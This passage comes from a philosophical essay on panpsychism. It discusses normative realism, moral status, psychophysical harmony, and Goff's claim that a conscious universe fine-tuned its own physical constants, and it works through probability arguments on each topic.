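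On this view, no one has any reasons in a universe that contains only iron stars, but it is still true there that any creature in agony would have a reason to want the agony to stop. When the first such creature appears, it gains a reason without any change in the basic normative truths.

These realists explain particular reasons by ordinary facts together with necessary truths, which they leave unexplained. Panpsychists can't object to this in principle, since they leave the experiences of basic things unexplained. Sepielli describes several views whose supporters go further and try to dissolve the question of how morality fits into the natural world, rather than answer it.

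A more serious worry is whether truths of this kind could settle what anyone should do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a case from Street in which two communities use evaluative words differently. It allows that both communities might state mind-independent truths, but holds that the underlying problem is how to act. If each community is right about its own kind of goodness, you still have to decide which kind to act on. Pannormists face this problem too. If you discovered that certain particles were collectively bad, you could still ask why you should do anything about it.

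The Israeli philosopher David Enoch defends robust realism, which Ingram (2016), in *Robustness in Moral Reality*, describes as belief in moral properties that don't reduce to natural ones, don't depend on minds, and have authority over everyone. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch argues for irreducible normative truths from the nature of deliberation:

1. If we can't give up a project, and something is indispensable to it, we are justified in believing in that thing.
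2. We can't give up deliberating about what to do.
3. Irreducible normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing in such truths.

When you choose between two jobs, you try to find out which you have more reason to take, rather than just picking one as you might pick between identical tins of soup. Enoch thinks this makes sense only if there is an answer to find. He compares his argument with the case for electrons, since physicists accept that electrons exist because their best explanations require them.

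An obvious objection is that needing something doesn't make it real. People lost in a desert need water, but their need is no evidence that there is any. Goff answers for Enoch that scientists also rely on assumptions they can't prove, such as that there is an external world and that careful use of the senses tells us about it. Allowing scientists these assumptions while forbidding deliberators theirs would be a double standard. This is a good reply to someone who rejects all unproved assumptions. But one could accept that your choice of job has a right answer and say that your own values determine it. The third step of Enoch's argument is therefore the doubtful one, and even if it is true, nothing about particles follows from the argument.

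### Reasons without realism

Constructivists such as Street hold that what you have reason to do follows from your values and the facts. You can be wrong about your reasons, because you can misunderstand the facts or fail to see what your values imply. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, a different kind of constructivist, argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, in themselves and in others. On either view, a universe in which nothing values anything contains no reasons, and faintly conscious particles would not change this unless they valued something.

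Constructivists can therefore explain reasons without making either value or experience basic, but many people find the implications unacceptable. Street accepts that someone who valued torture above everything else, and did so with perfect consistency, would have reason to torture. Korsgaard hopes to avoid this result, but critics doubt that she can show that valuing your own humanity commits you to valuing everyone's.

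Error theorists believe there are no normative reasons to explain. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that moral judgements attribute an objective authority to morality that nothing has. Bart Streumer extends this view to all normative judgements, including those about reasons. He accepts that there is therefore no reason to believe his theory, which makes it very hard to accept. But error theory is compatible with panpsychism, since every particle could have experience even if there were no normative reasons.

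Some theists ground goodness in God. The American philosopher Robert Adams holds that things are good by resembling God, and that our duties come from the commands of a loving God. A universe without creatures could then still contain goodness, and if God exists necessarily, there could not be a reality without any mind. The main difficulty goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. If kindness is good only because God is kind, it seems that cruelty would have been good if God had been cruel. Theists usually answer that God could not have been cruel. That may be true, but they then rely on a necessary truth about value without explaining it, much as Parfit and Scanlon do.

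Not all theists ground reasons in God. Goff describes an argument by the philosopher Richard Swinburne that God's perfect goodness follows from unlimited knowledge and power. God knows what there is most reason to do and has no contrary inclinations, so God will inevitably do it. Like Goff's account of a universe that acts on reasons, this argument takes the reasons for granted.

### Does everything that feels matter?

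Even if panpsychism can't explain why there are reasons, it might affect which reasons we have. Many philosophers accept sentientism, the view that a thing matters morally for its own sake if and only if it is conscious. If electrons are conscious, it seems to follow that they matter. Sentientists who think that every object is conscious would have to say that rocks matter as well.

Panpsychists can avoid this by accepting a narrower sentientism, on which only things capable of pleasant or unpleasant experiences matter. But we can imagine creatures that feel neither pleasure nor pain, yet think, have experiences and pursue long-term goals. Chalmers calls them Vulcans, after the aliens in *Star Trek*, and it seems wrong to treat them as if they did not matter. Roelofs therefore suggests that the things that matter are those whose experiences give them reasons to act. This would include Vulcans,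 but not an electron that had only a dull and indifferent sensation.

Panpsychists may not be able to limit electrons to sensations like that. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, point out that panpsychists want to be able to deduce human experience from that of particles. They doubt that anyone could deduce the agony of a broken leg from experiences that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Roelofs and Kuske reply that pain might arise from a blend of ingredients that are only somewhat like it. Morozov thinks this concedes too much, since physicalists also explain pain by things that don't hurt. Panpsychists can answer that they have a narrower gap to explain, since they start from other experiences.

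If electrons can feel pain or pleasure, the numbers become alarming. A human body contains roughly 2 × 10²⁸ electrons. Suppose that each of them matters only a billionth of a billionth as much as a person:

2 × 10²⁸ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 2 × 10¹⁰

The electrons in your body would together matter 20 billion times as much as you. Gottlieb and Fischer note that electrons last as long as the universe, so they would also have much more time than you to feel things.

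Gottlieb and Fischer nevertheless doubt that we should behave differently, because nobody knows what is good for an electron. *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*, by Brian Tomasik on the website Reducing Suffering, takes seriously the idea that basic physics contains traces of suffering. He has suggested that an electron moving away from another is crudely like an animal avoiding something harmful. But Roelofs and Kuske observe that the electron might equally be moving away because it finds distance pleasant. Physicists can destroy an electron by colliding it with a positron, which might deprive it of a good future or spare it a bad one.

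Morozov recommends caution in how we treat anything that might suffer. His example is an imaginary simple slime. The advice is sensible for slime, which we can leave alone, but we have no cautious option with electrons, because leaving them alone could be just as bad for them as interfering.

Morozov considers other replies. Panprotopsychists can say that particles have no experiences and so do not matter, but he thinks they then face the problem of how conscious subjects emerge. Panpsychists could also say that an experience matters only if its subject can evaluate it. In response, Morozov compares the slime, now imagined to feel pain but have no thoughts, with a robot that evaluates its own states but feels nothing. He argues that it would be wrong to torment the slime for fun, while the robot's own welfare gives us no reason to do anything. Finally, panpsychists could accept that everything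 matters. The ancient Manichaeans believed something like this, and held that even walking on the earth caused it pain. Morozov objects that most people who want to protect the environment are thinking of the creatures that live in it.

In *Is It Permissible to Make Moral Arguments Against Metaphysical Theories?*, Frolov objects that Morozov uses a moral argument against a metaphysical theory. The objection seems fair, because even if it would be bad for electrons to suffer, that isn't evidence that they don't. Frolov also rejects sentientism on independent grounds, arguing for example that the good memory of dead people has moral status.

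Larger minds inside a person may be a more serious problem than electrons. Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, presents a letter from "Vincent", who claims to be Coleman's visual cortex. Vincent contains billions of neurons, many more than a cat's brain has, and seems able to think. Yet he processes images day and night without choosing to, and he considers himself a slave. The letter is a joke with a serious point, because some panpsychists explain a human mind by the minds of brain regions, and we know much better what would be bad for a thinking creature than for an electron. Panpsychists who believe that small minds fuse into a large one can deny that anyone like Vincent exists. Others may have to accept that he exists and can't be freed, since removing him would kill the person he is part of.

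## Why do feelings fit what they make us do?

An electron moving away from another might dislike being close or enjoy the distance, and its movement doesn't show which. But in people and other animals, feelings seem to fit behaviour. Burns hurt and we pull away from fire, while food tastes good when we are hungry and we eat it. Philosophers use the term "psychophysical harmony" for this fit between what experiences are like and what they cause or represent. It seems too obvious to need explaining, and most people would say that evolution explains it.

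Imagine two species of lizard with exactly the same brains and bodies. When a lizard of either species touches a hot stone, its nerves fire, its muscles contract and it jumps back. One species feels pain, while the other feels intense pleasure. Both species would survive equally well, because a lizard's survival depends on how its body moves. Natural selection explains why lizards jump back from hot stones, but not why they feel pain rather than pleasure.

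Biologists have a good explanation of why injuries hurt. Pain makes animals withdraw from whatever is injuring them, which keeps them alive. But this explanation assumes that pain makes animals withdraw, and doesn't explain why it does. If pleasure had made animals withdraw, natural selection would have favoured animals that enjoyed being burnt.

Mørch points out in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* that James raised a similar puzzle in *The Principles of Psychology*. James argued against epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effects on the body. If it were true, he thought, it would be hard to see why burning should not be delightful and breathing an agony. He concluded that feelings do affect what we do. But this is not enough to solve the puzzle, because the second species of lizard still survives if its pleasure makes it jump back. We also need to know why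 the feeling that causes withdrawal is unpleasant.

### More than pain and pleasure

Cutter and Crummett's *Psychophysical Harmony* describes other kinds of fit. When you cup your hands to catch a ball, you usually see something round, which gives you a reason to believe that something round is there. The brain state that shapes your hands could conceivably have come with an experience of a triangle or of random static. People's reports about their experiences are also mostly true. People say that orange looks more like red than like green, and it does. If physical causes are enough to make them say this, they would have said it even if their only experience had been a constant buzzing noise.

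Cutter and Crummett argue that a common cause would not explain why our reports fit our experiences, even if the same brain state produces both. They compare two machines. One makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH" and a soft buzz before it prints "LOUD". A single mechanism that produces both the sounds and the words would explain these pairings. The other machine makes a high-pitched sound before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD". A single mechanism would explain why each word always follows the same sound, but not why the words describe the sounds correctly.

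### Harmony as evidence for God

Cutter and Crummett argue that harmony is strong evidence for theism. A good God would have a reason to want creatures that can respond sensibly to what they feel and see. If the laws linking brains to experiences have no purpose, there is no reason to expect such creatures. Most conceivable laws would produce a mismatch, including very simple ones, such as a law that links every brain state to the experience of the same buzzing noise.

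Suppose you initially think theism is one-tenth as probable as atheism, and that harmony is 50 times as likely on theism as on atheism. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1/10 × 50 = 5, which makes theism five times as probable as atheism. These numbers are illustrative, though Cutter and Crummett consider 50 very conservative. They don't need to show that God would probably create harmony. If the stars spelled out "I am the Alpha and the Omega", that would be strong evidence for God, even though nobody could have predicted that God would write it. Because the argument only compares likelihoods, it can't make theism certain, although *The Psychophysical Harmony Argument*, a journal article on their work, tries to make its conclusion certain.

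The existence of many universes wouldn't explain well why our feelings are in such harmony with our behaviour. People often explain lucky features of our universe by supposing that there are many universes with different laws, and that we have to find ourselves in one that allows observers to exist. But creatures that hated what they pursued could still observe their universe, even though they would be miserable, so the harmony would remain surprising.

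The philosopher Adam Pautz finds harmony "deeply troubling" but doubts that it supports belief in God. He asks why we should not equally believe in a God who loves cheese, given all the cheese on earth, or one who loves suffering. Cutter and Crummett reply that it would be arbitrary to suppose that God loves cheese, whereas an all-knowing being would know what there is reason to do and would plausibly do it.

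Appealing to a good God explains pleasure better than it explains suffering, because feelings can fit behaviour without being painful. A lizard that felt wonderful on grass and only slightly pleased on a hot stone would still have a reason to get off the stone. A good God who could choose any laws might be expected to prefer something like this. So the painful harmony we actually find between feelings and behaviour is weaker evidence for a good God than harmony in general would be.

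Cutter and Crummett acknowledge that harmony may be equally good evidence for theism and for other views on which the universe tends towards value, such as Nagel's.

### If pain is the state that makes us withdraw

Many physicalists will say that there is no coincidence to explain. Functionalists identify pain with whatever state has a certain role, such as registering damage and making the animal withdraw. On this view, a lizard in that state is in pain, so the species that enjoys hot stones is impossible. The match between pain and withdrawal is then no more a coincidence than the presence of water wherever there is H2O.

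Cutter and Crummett accept that if pain is the state that makes animals withdraw from things, this explains why pain and withdrawal go together. But functionalism in general is only the claim that pain is some functional state or other. Most physicalists admit that nobody could deduce what an experience is like from a description of the brain, so before looking at the evidence, it was conceivable that pain would turn out to be a state that makes animals approach things. A physicalist can specify from the start that pain is the withdrawal state, but this theory begins with a lower probability than functionalism in general because it is more specific.

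Cutter and Crummett add that harmony should persuade even people who begin by favouring physicalism. Suppose you are going to an island covered with boulders, and you think they are probably too heavy for anyone to move. If you arrive and find them in a neat circle, you should conclude that somebody could move them after all. Similarly, they think, harmony should persuade you that God chose the laws linking brains to experiences, and therefore that physicalism is false.

 

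This argument depends on treating the mismatched identities as serious possibilities. Cutter and Crummett assume that a mismatch is at least conceivable. A few physicalists deny this, just as they deny that zombies are conceivable. A more moderate physicalist could still doubt that the mismatched identities were ever as likely as the right one. We find it hard to take seriously the idea that pain might have been the state that makes animals return to whatever caused it. Perhaps this is only because we already know what pain does, as Cutter and Crummett would say, or perhaps we can tell what it does from how it feels.

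Another way to remove the coincidence is to say that pain is bad only because of what it makes us do. Whatever the second species of lizard felt on hot stones would then be bad because it made the lizards jump back. Cutter and Crummett reply by imagining a disembodied mind that has exactly the same experience as someone under torture. It has no limbs to pull away, yet its experience is surely just as bad. This seems right, though one could say that the experience is bad because the mind dislikes it. We would then have to explain why felt dislike goes with withdrawal, which is much the same puzzle.

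### Feelings that have effects because of how they feel

Mørch thinks we can tell from how pain feels what it will do. In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch calls this the phenomenal powers view: pain makes creatures try to avoid it because of how it feels, unless something interferes. People put up with the sting of cleaning a wound to prevent an infection, and masochists seem to seek pain for the pleasure that comes with it. Mørch sees no clear sign that anyone pursues pain purely for its own sake.

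David Hume argued that we never experience one thing making another happen. When one billiard ball hits another, we can always imagine the second ball staying still. Mørch agrees about billiard balls but thinks pain is different. She grants that we may be able to imagine pain having no effects, or some external law linking it to effects that don't fit how it feels. But if pain has effects because of how it feels, she finds it inconceivable that pain could make anyone pursue it.

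She illustrates this with Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. One day Maya is cured and touches a live wire. Assuming that the feeling has effects because of what it is like, she can tell at once that people will try to avoid it. She can tell this even if curiosity makes her keep hold of the wire, so that she never sees herself let go. By contrast, nobody could work out what a billiard ball will do from a single look at it.

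If Mørch is right, no lizard could jump back from a hot stone because the stone felt pleasant. Evolution can then explain why injuries hurt, since animals that found them painful would try to escape them, while animals that enjoyed them would seek them out and die. This fills the gap in James's argument. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* defends James but finds Mørch's version unsatisfactory as it stands. Its title suggests that the power to act might belong to the person who has the feeling.

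Patients with a rare disorder called pain asymbolia seem to be a counterexample. They say that they feel pain but that it doesn't hurt, and they have no wish to avoid it. Following the philosopher Nikola Grahek, Mørch answers that ordinary pain has two felt parts, a sensation and an unpleasantness, and that these patients have only the first. Her claim is therefore about unpleasant pain. By "unpleasant" she means a felt quality, not just "makes you want to avoid it", which would make the claim trivial. Other patients have reportedly felt pure unpleasantness that they could not describe further, which is some evidence that this quality exists.

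A more serious difficulty is that the view explains only why pain makes us try to avoid it. Cutter and Crummett find it hard to conceive of pain having very different effects within the mind, but easy to conceive of it having strange physical effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world. Even if pain must make you try to move your hand, something else must ensure that your hand moves. Mørch says we could accept as a basic principle that trying to do something tends to bring it about. She adds that if other feelings have similar powers, a single principle of this kind would replace many separate laws. That is progress, but it leaves part of the harmony unexplained.

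Phenomenal powers also don't lead directly to panpsychism, since a dualist could say that a soul's pains have them. To get to panpsychism, Mørch argues that feelings are the only causes whose workings we can grasp. If electrons have causal powers, those powers are therefore feelings, something close to feelings, or something unknown to us. Physicalists can accept that the powers are unknown. Mørch replies that they then can't rule out that the powers are feelings. This is true, but it gives physicalists little reason to believe that they are.

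### Matter that responds rationally

Goff has objected to Mørch that we can conceive of someone pursuing pain because of how it feels, though this would be very irrational. Mørch answers that this is no easier to conceive of if we suppose that nothing is really good or bad. Goff himself explains harmony by proposing, in *Why?*, that matter is by nature disposed to respond rationally to its experience. Pain gives a creature a reason to avoid it, and the creature withdraws because matter tends to do what its experience gives it reason to do.

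Goff also uses pan-agentialism to explain how consciousness evolved. In an interview with Big Think, he says that particles can't deliberate but may be "responding rationally to incredibly basic desires". As matter forms more complex organisms, their experience gives them more to respond to, until human beings can recognise reasons and think about them.

His main evidence is what he calls experiential understanding. If you hear a sentence in a language you know, you don't just hear sounds and react to them. You also have an experience of grasping what the sentence means. Goff imagines zombies that behave exactly as we do but lack this understanding. They would warn each other about floods and build bridges just as well as we do. In the interview he mentions AI and robotics, which he thinks have made it clear that very complex behaviour doesn't require consciousness. His argument goes roughly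 as follows:

1. Zombies without understanding would survive as well as we do.
2. So if matter simply follows the laws of physics, natural selection gives us no reason to expect creatures that understand.
3. If matter responds rationally to its experience, creatures that understand their situation will act more sensibly, so natural selection will favour understanding.
4. So the fact that we understand things is evidence for pan-agentialism.

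The second step is doubtful if understanding is just the ability to use information well, since the zombies would then have it. Goff thinks understanding involves more than that ability. In earlier work, which Cutter and Crummett discuss, he asked why conscious thoughts match behaviour if they are something over and above what the brain does. When you go to the fridge for a beer, you usually think there is beer in it and want some, but your movements could conceivably have gone with thoughts about anything. Cutter and Crummett agree that the match needs explaining if thoughts are something over and above what the brain does, but they consider that assumption very controversial.

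The third step makes reason fundamental as well as experience. Particles that merely felt something would be no more likely than particles that felt nothing to produce creatures that act sensibly. Goff therefore needs the stronger of the two panpsychist claims to explain the harmony between feelings and behavior. A dualist could use this claim too. The philosopher Bradford Saad has suggested a basic law by which an experience causes the physical state that is the most appropriate response to it. Such a law would explain why pain makes us withdraw even if particles felt nothing.

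### From particles to people

Pan-agentialists still have to explain how rational particles make up rational people, because rational parts don't always make a rational whole. If everyone in a burning theatre sensibly runs for the only door, they may block it so that nobody gets out. Likewise, every particle in your arm could respond perfectly to its own desires while your arm stayed in a fire.

Goff could say that the brain as a whole responds to your pain. But if its particles still move exactly as physicists predict, this response seems to add nothing. If they move differently, he faces the objection that scientists should have noticed the difference.

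Mørch's view has a similar gap. Even if an electron repels other electrons because of how it feels, this does not explain why the feelings of the particles in your brain add up to pain just when their movements add up to withdrawal. They might have added up to pleasure, or to nothing. If your pain has a power of its own, it must affect the particles, which again raises the question of whether physicists would have noticed. Pautz asks Russellian monists why we "won the experiential lottery", since matter could have had a different inner nature and given us quite different experiences. Mørch can answer that feelings with other effects could not have played the same part in an electron. To extend that answer to people, she needs an account of how feelings combine.

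Saad has a different argument from harmony to panpsychism, which aims to make the harmony less surprising without explaining it. Someone's winning a lottery is less surprising if millions of other people bought tickets and lost. Panpsychists believe in vast numbers of conscious things besides animals, and have no reason to think that those things' experiences fit their behaviour. If most kinds of experience don't fit, Saad argues, it is less striking that some do. People who think that only living things are conscious can't say this, because they would have to suppose that most animals' feelings don't match their behaviour, and then they couldn't tell what other animals feel.

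The comparison with a lottery seems weak, because the winners are not scattered at random. As far as we know, harmony occurs throughout the animal kingdom. If every ticket sold in one small town won a prize, learning that millions of tickets had lost elsewhere would do little to explain it. Saad's argument is also hard to reconcile with the other two, because he needs most experiences not to fit what they cause, whereas Mørch and Goff think that feelings, even in particles, tend to produce effects that suit them.

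Saad also replies to theists that if God wanted feelings to fit behaviour, it is odd that so little of the universe is alive. We might expect such a God to have given fitting experiences to particles and stars as well. Theists could accept this and become panpsychists, or they could say that God cares about creatures that can think and act, not about the total amount of harmony between feelings and behaviour.

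Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, also asks why the laws linking matter to experience apply to anything that actually exists. A law could have produced experience only in some arrangement of matter that never occurs, and the universe would then have contained no experience. Panpsychists have a good answer for particles, since they think basic matter has experience without needing any special arrangement. But only some arrangements of particles make an animal's mind, and panpsychists must still explain why those arrangements do.

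## Could a conscious universe explain why life is possible?

Some physical constants and initial conditions lie in the narrow ranges that permit life, which is known as fine-tuning. If some of these values had been slightly different, there would have been no chemistry, and so no arrangement of particles would have made an animal's mind. Many theists think God chose these values. Goff thinks the universe is conscious and chose them itself, and much of his case for a cosmic purpose rests on this idea.

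### Numbers that permit life

A common example is the strong nuclear force, which holds the nuclei of atoms together. When hydrogen fuses into helium, it turns a fraction of its mass into energy, and that fraction, 0.007, is one measure of the force's strength. Goff, drawing on the astronomer Martin Rees, says that at 0.006 or below, hydrogen would have been the only element. At 0.008 or above, all the hydrogen would have turned into heavier elements, leaving none to form water. If gravity had been slightly stronger compared with electromagnetism, a typical sun would have burned for about 10,000 years instead of 10 billion, too short for complex life to evolve.

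In *Cosmological fine-tuning* (Lewis, Barnes and Goff, 2025), the physicists Geraint Lewis and Luke Barnes count 31 constants and initial conditions that physicists can measure but can't derive from their equations. One of these, the Higgs vacuum expectation value, sets the typical mass of the basic particles. In our universe, protons and neutrons form 92 naturally occurring elements, and chemists have catalogued more than 119 million compounds. If the Higgs value were too large, hydrogen would be the only element, and its atoms could only join in pairs. If it were too small, protons would turn into neutrons and there would be no atoms at all.

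Gough (2026) complains that these debates lack scientific definitions of life. The omission matters for borderline cases, but not much for a universe of neutrons. Lewis and Barnes mostly compare universes where things can stick together with universes where they can't, and it is hard to see how anything could live in the second kind.

### How the odds are worked out

To turn fine-tuning into a probability, one divides two ranges:

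chance of life = range of values that permit life ÷ range of values that were possible

Physicists can estimate the range of a constant's values that permits complex things by calculating what would happen if the constant were different. They can't measure the range of possible values, because they have only one universe to observe. Lewis and Barnes count a value as possible if the equations still make sense with it. For the Higgs value, they conclude that less than one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible range permits complex things.

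Dark energy, which makes the universe expand faster and faster, gives a much smaller fraction. Quantum theory seems to predict 10¹²⁰ times more of it than astronomers observe. Stars might still form if there were a hundred times more than there is, but not if there were far more than that. If any amount up to the predicted one was possible, about 100 ÷ 10¹²⁰, or 10⁻¹¹⁸, of the range permits life. Treating the two constants as independent gives:

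10⁻¹¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻¹³⁴

This is close to the overall figure of 1 in 10¹³⁶ that Barnes published in 2019. The physicist Lee Smolin had estimated 1 in 10²²⁹ twenty years earlier. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10⁹³, but this needn't mean that anyone miscalculated, because the result depends on which constants you include, how wide a range you allow each of them, and whether you treat all values in the range as equally likely. Making the range ten times wider for each of 30 constants lowers the chance by a factor of 10³⁰. If you allow a constant to have any value up to infinity, every finite range becomes an infinitely small share of the whole, and the method breaks down.

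The published odds are therefore not measurements, and they could change greatly as physics advances. Dark energy supplies most of the zeros in the calculation above, and Lewis and Barnes say that some unknown process may cancel nearly all the predicted dark energy. If physicists found a process that had to leave about the observed amount, the odds would go from 1 in 10¹³⁴ to 1 in 10¹⁶, which would still be a remarkable coincidence.

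### Does fine-tuning need an explanation?

According to Lewis, many physicists respond that this is the only universe we can study, so we should accept its laws. They hope for a final theory in which every constant follows from mathematics. Lewis calls this naive, because we could still ask why the universe follows that mathematics and not some other. He is right that we could ask, but the constants couldn't vary within such a theory, so we could no longer calculate odds by varying them.

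*The Fine Tuning Argument Unmasked*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, objects that the argument depends on a "highly dubious assumption" that every fact that could have been otherwise has a rational explanation. But one can look for an explanation of fine-tuning without assuming this. If you found pebbles on a beach that spelled a long English word, you would suspect that someone had arranged them, even if you believed that many facts have no explanation. In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, Fumagalli reviews this and other criticisms and concludes that they damage some versions of the argument but don't show that fine-tuning needs no explanation. He recognises that this doesn't favour any particular explanation.

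Goff also uses the pebbles to show that improbability alone doesn't call for an explanation. Any exact arrangement of pebbles is extremely improbable, but an ordinary scatter doesn't surprise anyone. Similarly, if the strong force had been 0.009, and only universes with that value contained exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons, the universe would have been "fine-tuned" for that number of neutrons, but this wouldn't need explaining. Goff thinks life is different because it has great value. He adds that this value must be objective. If life is good only because we like it, there is little to explain, since evolved creatures are likely to value life and can exist only where life is possible.

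His own example suggests this is not quite right. A word spelled in pebbles needn't have any great objective value. We suspect a person arranged them because people are far more likely than waves to spell words. Our reason to doubt chance seems to be that another hypothesis makes the result much more likely. A multiverse, a vast collection of universes with different constants, would make it likely that life exists somewhere even if life were worthless.

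Value realism has a more important role in explanations that appeal to a mind. Sober, who criticised Nagel's demand that minds be likely, also argues that we can't predict what a cosmic designer would do, because we know only human designers. A designer with arbitrary tastes might prefer tungsten or chaos to life. Goff answers that an agent who acts on reasons rather than arbitrary desires would probably make something worth making. This answer requires that some things are worth making whatever anyone wants, and that we know roughly what they are. Mapping Ignorance's *Raiders of the lost purpose (3)* (2024) points out that even if there are objective values, human values might not match them.

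### A universe that chooses

Goff's explanation starts from a conscious universe whose parts depend on the whole. In 2017 he suggested that its consciousness was probably a "mess" without any thought. Such a universe might have had a built-in tendency to settle on the constants that permit life. But this tendency would then be as great a coincidence as the constants themselves.

Goff therefore adds that the universe can recognise reasons and act on them, as you do when you choose a restaurant because you would enjoy the food. Your ability presumably depends on your brain. Goff treats the universe's ability as basic, as theists do with God's, and proposes that everything the universe does is an exercise of it. He argues that this fits everything we can observe. We observe electrons behaving in regular ways without observing what makes them do so, which could be the universe's decisions.

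The universe must also know what its choices would lead to, because life appeared billions of years after the constants took their values. Goff proposes that it has a basic tendency to mentally represent the complete consequences of each option. He admits that this makes his theory a good deal more complex, and suggests that something simpler might explain the tendency. If the universe is directly aware of its own power to act, it is aware of what that power could produce. This includes its own later states, each with a power to act, so it is also aware of what those powers could produce, and so on without end.

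A universe can't choose its laws before it exists, as a creator outside it could. Goff places the choice in the Planck epoch, the first 10⁻⁴³ seconds, about which physicists currently know very little. He suggests that the laws of that period fixed the form of the later laws but not the numbers in them. For example, they might have fixed how electric repulsion weakens with distance but not how strong it is compared with gravity. In his view, the universe then chose numbers that permit intelligent life, because intelligent life is valuable.

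Finally, Goff interprets the laws of physics as the limits of the universe's power. At any moment, the universe does what it has most reason to do among the things the laws allow. It can't create or destroy energy, for example, so it can only change itself. He uses these limits to explain why a universe that responds to value contains so much that is bad.

One could ask why the universe should be good at recognising reasons rather than mistaken or perverse. Goff answers that a flawless ability is simpler than one with a particular flaw. He borrows this idea from Swinburne, who points out that scientists thought light had infinite speed until they had evidence that it didn't. The example supports the idea as a starting point, but it also shows that the simplest guess can be wrong.

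Another question is how the universe can think at all. As Mapping Ignorance points out, a tiger needs a complicated nervous system to catch its prey, whereas Goff's universe compares the entire futures of many possible universes without anything like a brain. *Consciousness and Fundamental Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that Goff can't explain why the universe has the precise features it would need to fine-tune itself. Goff can reply that theists also leave God's knowledge unexplained. But most theists think of God as unlike anything in nature, while Goff identifies his cosmic mind with the physical universe, so it is more surprising that this mind doesn't depend on any physical organisation.

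### What changed in 2023

In *Why?*, Goff sets out a more general claim, the Value-Selection Hypothesis, that certain constants have their values "because they allow for a universe containing things of significant value" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose*). This could be true without a conscious universe. In an interview with Burnett for the John Templeton Foundation, Goff lists the other possibilities he considers in the book: a creator who is bad, amoral or limited in power, or impersonal laws with a purpose built into them.

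The conscious universe is also less of an exception in the book than in the earlier article, where only the universe had a basic ability to respond to reasons. The book adds pan-agentialism, the view that particles respond rationally too. Goff identifies the mind that chose the constants with the wave function of the universe, the mathematical object physicists use to describe the state of everything in quantum theory. On his view, the wave function considers its options and "acts by choosing the best one". Its purpose also changes in the book, where it wants matter to realise its rational nature more fully, in creatures that understand the world.

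In *Review of Philip Goff, Why?*, the quantum physicist Snoke (2024) calls Goff's particle-based version of panpsychism "not even wrong" because particles in modern physics are only vibrations in underlying fields. Goff also considers fields, and his move to the wave function avoids this criticism. But the move provides no new evidence that the universe thinks, since physicists use the wave function in the same way whether or not it is conscious.

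*Cosmological fine-tuning* contains an even later version of Goff's view, which he calls limited pantheism. He now describes the conscious universe as a God of limited power. Parrish (2022) had already argued in *Philip Goff's Cosmopsychism* that Goff's view was a form of theism.

### Ten tosses of a coin

All these explanations make fine-tuning more likely than chance does. We can compare any two of them as we compared panpsychism and physicalism, by multiplying the old odds by how many times more likely fine-tuning is on one theory than on the other.

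People can easily abuse this rule by adding details to a theory until it predicts whatever happened. Miles Donahue, a doctoral student at Oxford, warns against this in *Of simulations and conscious universes*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*. He borrows a coin example from the philosopher Tyler Hildebrand.

Suppose you toss a coin ten times and get a jumble of heads and tails. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences, so the chance of getting that one was 1 in 1,024. Now suppose you initially think it a thousand times less likely that a demon controlled the coin than that the tosses were ordinary. A demon might equally have wanted any sequence, so the chance of this one is still 1 in 1,024, and the demon remains a thousand times less likely than ordinary tosses.

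The person then suggests a demon who wanted exactly this sequence. Such a demon would certainly have produced it, so the result is 1,024 times more likely than it would be by chance. But there are 1,024 equally plausible demons of this kind, one for each sequence, and they have to share the original odds of 1 to 1,000. The odds for this particular demon start at 1 to 1,024,000, and the rule gives:

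1/1,024,000 × 1,024 = 1/1,000

Adding the detail has gained nothing, because it lowered the starting odds by as much as it improved the prediction.

The result would be different if the coin had landed heads every time. Perhaps one meddling demon in ten would want ten heads in a row, since that sequence is striking. The odds for such a demon would start at 1 to 10,000, and ten heads would raise them to about 1 to 10. So a detailed theory can gain from the evidence if we have an independent reason to expect the details. Goff thinks the value of life gives us such a reason when the theory is about an agent who responds to value.

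### Laws that aim at life

The same reason is harder to apply to Nagel's teleological laws. Goff prefers these laws in one respect, since they explain cosmic purpose without adding a mind. He calls them the most parsimonious account in a passage from his book quoted in *Why?* (Knight-Jadczyk, 2024). But he thinks designers offer a deeper explanation, so neither theory is clearly better. His own view is supposed to combine both advantages.

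A teleological law without a mind behind it could have aimed at anything, so supposing only that some such law exists makes life no more likely than it is by chance. We can specify that the law aims at life, but Donahue argues that this is like explaining a particular sequence by positing a demon who prefers that sequence. He concludes that a law aimed at life would have a prior probability as low as the chance of fine-tuning itself, perhaps 1 in 10¹³⁶.

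This probability seems too low. A law that favoured complexity would be simpler to state than one that favoured an arbitrary list of 31 numbers. If simpler laws are more likely, as Donahue believes simpler theories are in general, laws that favour complexity and therefore life should get much more than an equal share of the probability, though nobody knows how much more. But he is right that these laws need something to explain their direction, or at least to make it less surprising.

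Donahue also thinks some versions explain very little. If a law is just a summary of what happens, a law that the universe develops towards life restates that it does. If the universe has a natural capacity to produce life, we want to know what that capacity consists in. A biologist can explain how an acorn grows into an oak through its DNA and cell chemistry. Donahue compares an explanation that lacks this kind of detail to a joke by the French playwright Molière, in which a student says that opium makes people sleep because it has a power to make people sleep.

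### Goodness without a mind

Perhaps the laws aim at life because life is good. According to axiarchism, which Leslie defends, the universe exists because it is good that it exists, without needing a mind or mechanism to bring it about. Leslie argues that it would have been sad, in a way, if nothing had existed, because something good could have existed instead. He thinks this need for a good world might be enough to create one.

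One option Donahue gives axiarchists is to say that goodness causes the universe to exist. But goodness is abstract, and philosophers normally think that abstract things, such as numbers, don't cause anything. Leslie replies that squareness can stop a peg from fitting into a round hole. Donahue answers that the peg's own wooden corners stop it, not squareness in general.

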